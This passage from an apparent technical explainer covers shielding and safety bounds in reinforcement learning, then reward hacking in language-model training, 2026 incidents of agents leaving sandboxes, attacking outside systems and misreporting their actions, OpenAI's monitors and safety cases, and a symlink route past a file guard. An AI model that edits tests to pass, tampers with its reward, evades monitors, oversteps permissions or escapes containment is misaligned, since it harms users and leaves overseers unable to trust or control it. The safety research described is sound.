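A designer who keeps the shield has to run it at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this computational overhead on two navigation tasks. They trained more than 250 agents per task and selected the five best. In the simpler task, Particle World, these five reached the goal in 91% to 97% of trials and had no collisions in 100 random trials. For each of the five, a verifier still found inputs that would make the agent drive into a wall.

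In further runs without a shield, the five agents had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. At a collision rate of 0.33%, the probability of no collisions in 100 trials is 72%, so the earlier result was unsurprising. Adding a shield removed all the collisions but made each episode take 31 to 40 times as much computing time. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, so most of that time was spent checking actions that were already safe.

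Corsi and colleagues reduce the cost by finding out in advance where the network needs no shield:

1. ε-ProVe, the sampling program from the section on individual decisions, divides the input space into regions that appear safe and regions that may not be.
2. The verifier Marabou checks the regions that appear safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, which numbered about 60,000 in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which costs time but doesn't weaken the guarantee.
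4. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input is in one of the merged regions.

| Task | Computing time with a full shield | With a guided shield | Steps on which the guided shield ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times | 29% to 45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1% to 62% |

The times are relative to the same network without a shield. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy in Particle World, but the designer has to do it only once. Corsi and colleagues skipped this step in Mapless Navigation to save time, so the savings in the second row come with only a statistical guarantee. ε-ProVe may have classified a region as safe even though a small part of it is unsafe.

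The method also has the limits of step-wise verification. If the property allowed the car to accelerate too close to the wall, the shield would not intervene on the turn that causes the crash.

### Staying close to a tested policy

If nobody has a model of the environment, a designer can start from a policy that has already done well in tests and limit how far a new policy may depart from it. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, derive a bound on the new policy's risk. They require that in every state s, the new policy's probability of choosing any action a is at most α times the base policy's:

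$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \le \alpha\, \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)$$

With α = 1.5, an action that the base policy takes 2% of the time may have a probability of up to 3%, and an action that it never takes remains forbidden. (For continuous actions, the same condition applies to probability densities.)

The probability of a particular run is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Changing the policy affects only the action probabilities. Each of them grows by a factor of at most α, so a run of T steps becomes at most α^T times as likely. Adding up all the runs that violate the safety property gives

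$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{violation}) \le \alpha^{T} P_{\text{base}}(\text{violation})$$

The unknown transition probabilities cancel out, so the tester only has to estimate the base policy's risk from simulated or real runs.

Cloete and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. The base policy learned from a sparse reward of +1 at the goal and −0.25 at the hazard. They used about 10,000 test runs to set an upper limit of 0.9% on its violation probability, with a one-in-ten-million chance that this limit was wrong. They then trained a faster policy. At every step, their program replaced the new policy's action distribution with the closest one that met the condition on α. Each replacement took a few milliseconds.

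| α | Guaranteed limit on violations | Limit estimated from 1,000 runs of the new policy | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.9% | about 2.5% | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | about 10% | about 2.5% | 13.7 |
| 100 | None | about 2.5% | 12.0 |

The estimated limit for the base policy is higher than the guaranteed one only because the estimate comes from fewer runs. The guarantee is extremely conservative. A 2% gain in speed raises its risk limit elevenfold, and above α = 1.25 it provides no assurance, although the tests found no clear increase in violations even at α = 100.

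The bound grows so fast because it assumes that every action in a dangerous run becomes more likely by the full factor. To keep it useful, Cloete and colleagues made the robot choose actions only a tenth as often and reduced the time limit from 100 steps to 21. With 100 steps and the same 0.9% for the base policy, a limit of 10% would require α below about 1.024.

The guarantee covers the training of the faster policy, because the robot uses only the adjusted distribution. It doesn't cover the training of the base policy, which had several violations. A designer would have to train that policy in a simulator or with physical protection, and then test it in the real environment.

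### Always keeping a way back

A shield that has a model of how the robot moves can avoid computing the whole set of safe states. PS2-RL, the method of Yun and colleagues, checks at each step whether a backup policy could still bring the robot to safety. For the car, the backup policy could be to brake every turn until it stands still, which counts as safe. From speed 3, the car would need three free tiles to stop. A backup policy that brakes only every other turn would need six, so the shield would have to slow the car much earlier. A poor backup policy therefore makes the shield more cautious but not less safe.

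The method trains in two phases. First, the backup policy learns, from the goal-only reward described earlier, to reach the small region where a proven controller takes over. Then the agent learns its actual task. At every step, the program simulates the backup policy from the current state, calculates how changing the agent's next action would affect the simulated path, and picks the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed. Nobody has to verify the backup policy in advance, because the simulation shows whether it works from the current state.

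Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on a lane-keeping task with three state dimensions and on a simulated quadrotor with ten. The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 m, above the safety ceiling of 3 m. They trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 episodes.

| Method on the quadrotor task | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
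| PS2-RL with a learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| SAC with a high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Constrained policy optimization | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| SAC with the Lagrangian method | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

Both versions of PS2-RL were safe in every episode, but learning the backup policy more than halved the error. The learned policy could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%, so the shield had to intervene less in that part of the loop.

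When Yun and colleagues removed the shield after training, the share of safe episodes fell to 0%. This contrasts with the results of Carr and colleagues, probably because the two studies used different rewards. In the grid tasks, entering a hazard reduced the agent's reward, so an agent that met hazards had an incentive to avoid them. The quadrotor's reward depended on following a loop that passed through the ceiling. The shield kept the quadrotor below the ceiling, but the reward did not penalize attempts to cross it. A shield can therefore keep an agent safe in every episode while the agent learns a policy that would violate the limit without it.

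Adding the shield only after training also gave 100% safety, but the tracking error was 41% to 45% higher than when the agent trained with the shield. Training this way lets the agent adapt to the actions it can take.

The computation is fast enough for many robots. In tests by Yun and colleagues on a powerful graphics processor, each decision took 0.62 milliseconds for the quadrotor with a ceiling and 0.82 milliseconds with two walls added. The second training phase took 12.75 and 14.4 hours, respectively. The computation needed to simulate the backup policy grows roughly with the cube of the number of state dimensions, whereas the size of a grid of states grows exponentially.

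The proof assumes that the robot starts in a state from which the backup policy works, that the controller reacts quickly enough, and that the model of the robot's motion is exact and deterministic. An upward gust missing from the model could push the quadrotor through the ceiling even though every simulated escape route stays below it.

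## What does training on task success alone imply for language-model agents?

Developers also use success-only rewards to train language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Ayoub and colleagues treat this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, each action adds one token, and an end token finishes the episode. If the model is an agent with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, the tools' output is also added to the text.

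In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the reward as 1 if the check succeeds and 0 otherwise. The method suits tasks such as math problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. For an agent, the program can check the computer's final state.

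Training usually also discourages large changes to the model. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[f] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where f is the checker's 0 or 1. The second term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before this training, and β sets its weight.

### Eight attempts at one task

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this training, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt i, with reward R_i, gets the weight

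$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433. Each success gets a weight of 0.25/0.433 = +0.58, and each failure gets −0.75/0.433 = −1.73. The update makes all the tokens in an attempt more or less likely according to this weight, as in REINFORCE with a baseline, so a harmful step in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the useful ones.

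If all eight attempts in a group fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group's mean, so the correctness reward gives no signal. A model that succeeds in 99% of its attempts has no failures in 92% of its groups, so most of its training contains no information about the failures that remain.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the checker only runs the program's tests.

| What the agent does | Tests | Weight |
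|---|---|---|
| Breaks the program | Fail | −1.73 |
| Fixes the bug but deletes the user's unrelated notes | Pass | +0.58 |
| Fixes the bug with a password it had no permission to use | Pass | +0.58 |
| Changes the tests so that they always pass | Pass | +0.58 |
| Stops to ask for a permission it needs | Fail | −1.73 |

The checker detects damage that makes the tests fail, just as a goal-only reward detects lava. Deleting the notes is like breaking the glass ornament. The last row is the language-model equivalent of refusing a dangerous trip.

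Whether training makes a harmful action more common depends on how that action is related to success. Suppose four of the eight attempts use the forbidden password and all four succeed, while two of the other four do. The attempts with the password have an average weight of +0.58 and those without it −0.58, so the update favours using the password. If three attempts in each set of four had succeeded, both averages would be zero and the update would favour neither.

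### Refusals after training on maths and code

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, prove a general version of the second case. They assume that each attempt follows one of finitely many token paths, and that path r succeeds with probability g(r) and is safe with probability s(r). The policy that maximises the objective above takes path r with a probability proportional to

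$$p_{\text{ref}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

where p_ref(r) is the reference model's probability of taking that path. If g and s are statistically independent, giving more weight to successful paths leaves the average safety unchanged.

The assumption of independence fails for the password. Suppose the reference model uses it in 10% of attempts, all of which succeed, while the other attempts succeed half the time. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses the password in 94% of attempts. Cho and colleagues also derive a limit on the change in safety that doesn't assume independence, but here that limit is 2.8, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't change by more than 1.

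Their experiments measured refusals by giving Qwen2.5 models 1,418 harmful or controversial prompts before and after training on mathematics or code. Two other models rated the answers for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changed the average score by −0.019, which is indistinguishable from no change. Supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn by copying worked solutions, raised the average by 0.828.

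The effect of RLVR varied between models. On BeaverTails, the largest set of prompts, the share of harmful answers rose in four of the six RLVR models, including the largest, where it went from 9.9% to 15.7%. The average share fell because of two models that started from a version specialised in mathematics, which had given harmful answers to 62.6% of these prompts before training. Supervised fine-tuning still did much worse, raising the share in the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, to 27.5% with one dataset and 50.3% with another.

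These tests used chat prompts without tools, so they show whether a model still declines a harmful request. An agent could decline every such request and still delete files while carrying out a harmless one.

A developer can also add safety to the reward. *AlphaAlign* (2025) uses prompts labelled as safe or unsafe and rewards the model if its answer fits the label, with a second reward for helpfulness. This removes the need for independence on the labelled prompts. For an agent, someone would also have to label its actions, and whether an action such as deleting a file is safe depends on the task.

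### When cheating passes the check

Changing the tests instead of fixing the bug is an example of reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designer did not intend. In the 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that models that learned to hack the company's own training tasks also behaved badly in unrelated evaluations.

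In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The training tasks were programming problems with three built-in ways to cheat. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt did not mention the cheats, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents that described them. The models received a reward of 4 for passing the tests and 1 for using the required format.

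When the prompt included the cheats, all four models learned to use them at most settings of β, despite the instruction. After training on the documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The Olmo models then gave misaligned responses in 5.7% to 12.8% of cases, averaged over several tests. Most of the increase came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%.

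Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way but with the cheats disabled, which helps separate the effect of cheating from that of reinforcement learning. The larger Olmo model became clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. The result for the smaller one was less certain because its comparison model also became slightly misaligned. In a version that combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned. The documents alone raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. Cheating was therefore easy to produce, but its wider effects varied between models.

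*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that found more severe effects. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model left its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to avoid monitoring. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

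Comparing the model before and after training shows that the training caused the change, but not how much of the change came from cheating and how much from reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Training a second model for as long on corrected versions of the same environments would help separate the two. Qi and colleagues chose the environments because they were flawed, to show what training could plausibly look like without the effort Anthropic normally puts into preventing hacks.

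The model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a way to earn reward by misbehaving. On its alignment blog, OpenAI calls such behaviour reward-seeking, meaning that the model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. Training can't separate doing the task properly from satisfying the grader if both always earn the same reward, as with the coin that always lay at the end of the level.

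### Agents outside their authorised scope in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, an agent that OpenAI was training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was because the model was not always honest about what it had done, and because it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools even when this might be unsafe (quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI said Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused after the chatbot incident.

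It is harder to establish why the agents acted this way. Qi and colleagues put the model they had trained on hackable tasks into a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, where it tried to fetch the answer key and take over the grader. In tests like this one, its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. This is direct evidence about that model but only indirect evidence about the agents in the real incident. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why a model acted. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, some models wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then cheated anyway, more often with a larger β.

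None of this evidence isolates sparse reward as the cause. That would require training two models that differ only in how often they receive a reward. A dense reward can have the same flaw, since an agent that gets a point for each passed test also gains by changing the tests. Qi and colleagues tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the recent incidents. Their conclusion concerns faulty checkers, whether they give reward once or at every step.

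### Pauses, monitors and safety cases

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the changes. The company isolated untrusted code more strictly and removed shared services that an agent might exploit. It also extended its monitoring, in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation required for the activity it covers.

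Unlike a shield, such a monitor may act after the harmful step. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and its staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. If the alert and the review both take the full time, the agent can continue for an hour after detection.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new capabilities make AI models harder to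 analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures for alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, developers would repair faulty training tasks and penalise attempts to exploit them. In the example with eight attempts, suppose two of the six successes came from changing the tests. If the checker gave those two a reward of 0, four attempts would count as successes, and the weight of each cheating attempt would change from +0.58 to −1. This works only for cheats that are detected. The proposal also hides the model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to conceal its plans in it.

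In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜淑情 describes how OpenAI would review the documents. A member of another team looks for weaknesses and writes a report, which the training team has to answer. Several senior leaders then examine the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, researchers would remove or change parts of the training to find the cause, and OpenAI would publish the findings. Such experiments could provide the missing comparison between rewards.

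The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the account to later stages and said the company had introduced safety cases. It also concluded that developers should train frontier models without live internet access and not rely on sandboxes alone.

By December, OpenAI's leaders were proposing common standards that would require every company to show adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal does not settle who would enforce them. The proposal would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these measurements are hard to compare between companies.

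### Model-checking a language model

A formal proof of safety needs a mathematical model of the agent and its environment, unlike a safety case, which can rest on tests and expert judgement. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) show in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* that such a proof is possible for small tasks. They extended COOL-MC, which builds a policy's Markov chain and passes it to the model checker Storm.

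For each reachable state, the program writes a prompt describing the task and that state. The language model answers, and a parser turns the answer into an action, or uses a default action if it finds no valid one. The policy therefore consists of the prompt, the model and the parser, so rewording the prompt creates a different policy that needs a new check.

Gross and colleagues compared five small open models, which were not trained on the tasks, with policies trained by DQN. Each figure is the probability of eventually reaching the hazard.

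| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into water on Frozen Lake | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n, e4b | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DQN | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

On Frozen Lake, an agent that moves at random falls into the water about 99% of the time, so four of the models did hardly better than chance. Mistral's risk was 0, compared with 0.18 for DQN, but Mistral's chain has only 4 states and 10 transitions, exactly what a policy that always answers "up" would produce. The edge of the map blocks the upward move, and the slippery ice carries the agent back and forth along the top row, which has no holes. The agent is safe because it never gets near the goal, so a query for the probability of reaching the goal without falling in would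 have given 0.

The taxi comparison also calls for caution, because the language models were prompted only to reach the petrol station, while the DQN policy had learned to transport passengers too. The DQN policy's chain had 252 states, while the language models' chains had at most 11.

These models are much weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so the risks in the table are weak evidence about current systems. The limits of the method matter more. The program fixes the random seed so that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the result doesn't cover other seeds. COOL-MC also still requires a policy without memory and an environment written as an MDP.

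Speed is another obstacle, because DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Building and checking its 17-state chain for Frozen Lake took more than four hours, or about 15 minutes per state. At that rate, the blood bank's 5,209-state chain would take about 54 days.

### What a proof about tool use would need

An agent with a command line and a web browser has too many possible states to list. Its decisions depend on all the text so far, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The state also includes every file and remote service that the agent can affect. Even if each tool call had only two possible replies, 100 calls could produce about 10³⁰ different histories.

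Nobody has a transition model for such an environment either. The model would have to specify what an unfamiliar website may return, how other people's software reacts and what other agents do. A model that treated every reply as possible would miss none, but a worst-case safety check would then have to account for replies that no real service would send, and it would reject almost every useful action.

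The list of hazards may be the hardest part to write. "The agent deletes a file" can't go on the list if users sometimes ask the agent to delete files. "The agent does something the user has not authorised" is closer to what the designer means, but a program can't evaluate it without interpreting the user's instructions.

Testers can still estimate risks from sample runs, assuming the agent behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. That assumption fails for a model like the one Qi and colleagues trained, because its behaviour depends on whether a grader is visible. More test runs of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it still would not apply to deployment.

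The software around the agent is a more promising target for proof. Suppose an agent may change files only in its project folder, and a guard program checks each file's name before the agent writes to it. The agent can create a link inside the folder to a file elsewhere, then write to the link. Both steps pass the check, but the second changes a file outside the folder. Like the rule that let the car accelerate until it could no longer stop, the check allows a step that looks safe but makes a later violation possible.

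If the guard instead finds the file's true location at the moment of each write, an engineer can try to prove that no sequence of requests changes a file outside the folder. The proof would treat the agent's requests as arbitrary, so it would hold for any language model, however capable or badly trained. The engineer would have to model the guard and the file system, but not the internet or the user's intentions.

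Such a proof doesn't cover harm the agent can do within its permissions, such as deleting the user's only copy of a document in the project folder. It also holds only if every request passes through the guard. A shared service outside the sandbox could carry out a forbidden request on the agent's behalf, so OpenAI recommends attacking every service a model could reach in training, including internet caches.

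OpenAI checks its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. Their failure to escape is evidence only about those models, and a stronger one might find a way out. Agents also get more permissions after training, when employees and customers give them access to real files and accounts. A proof that the training sandbox has no route to the internet doesn't cover an agent that needs the internet for its work.
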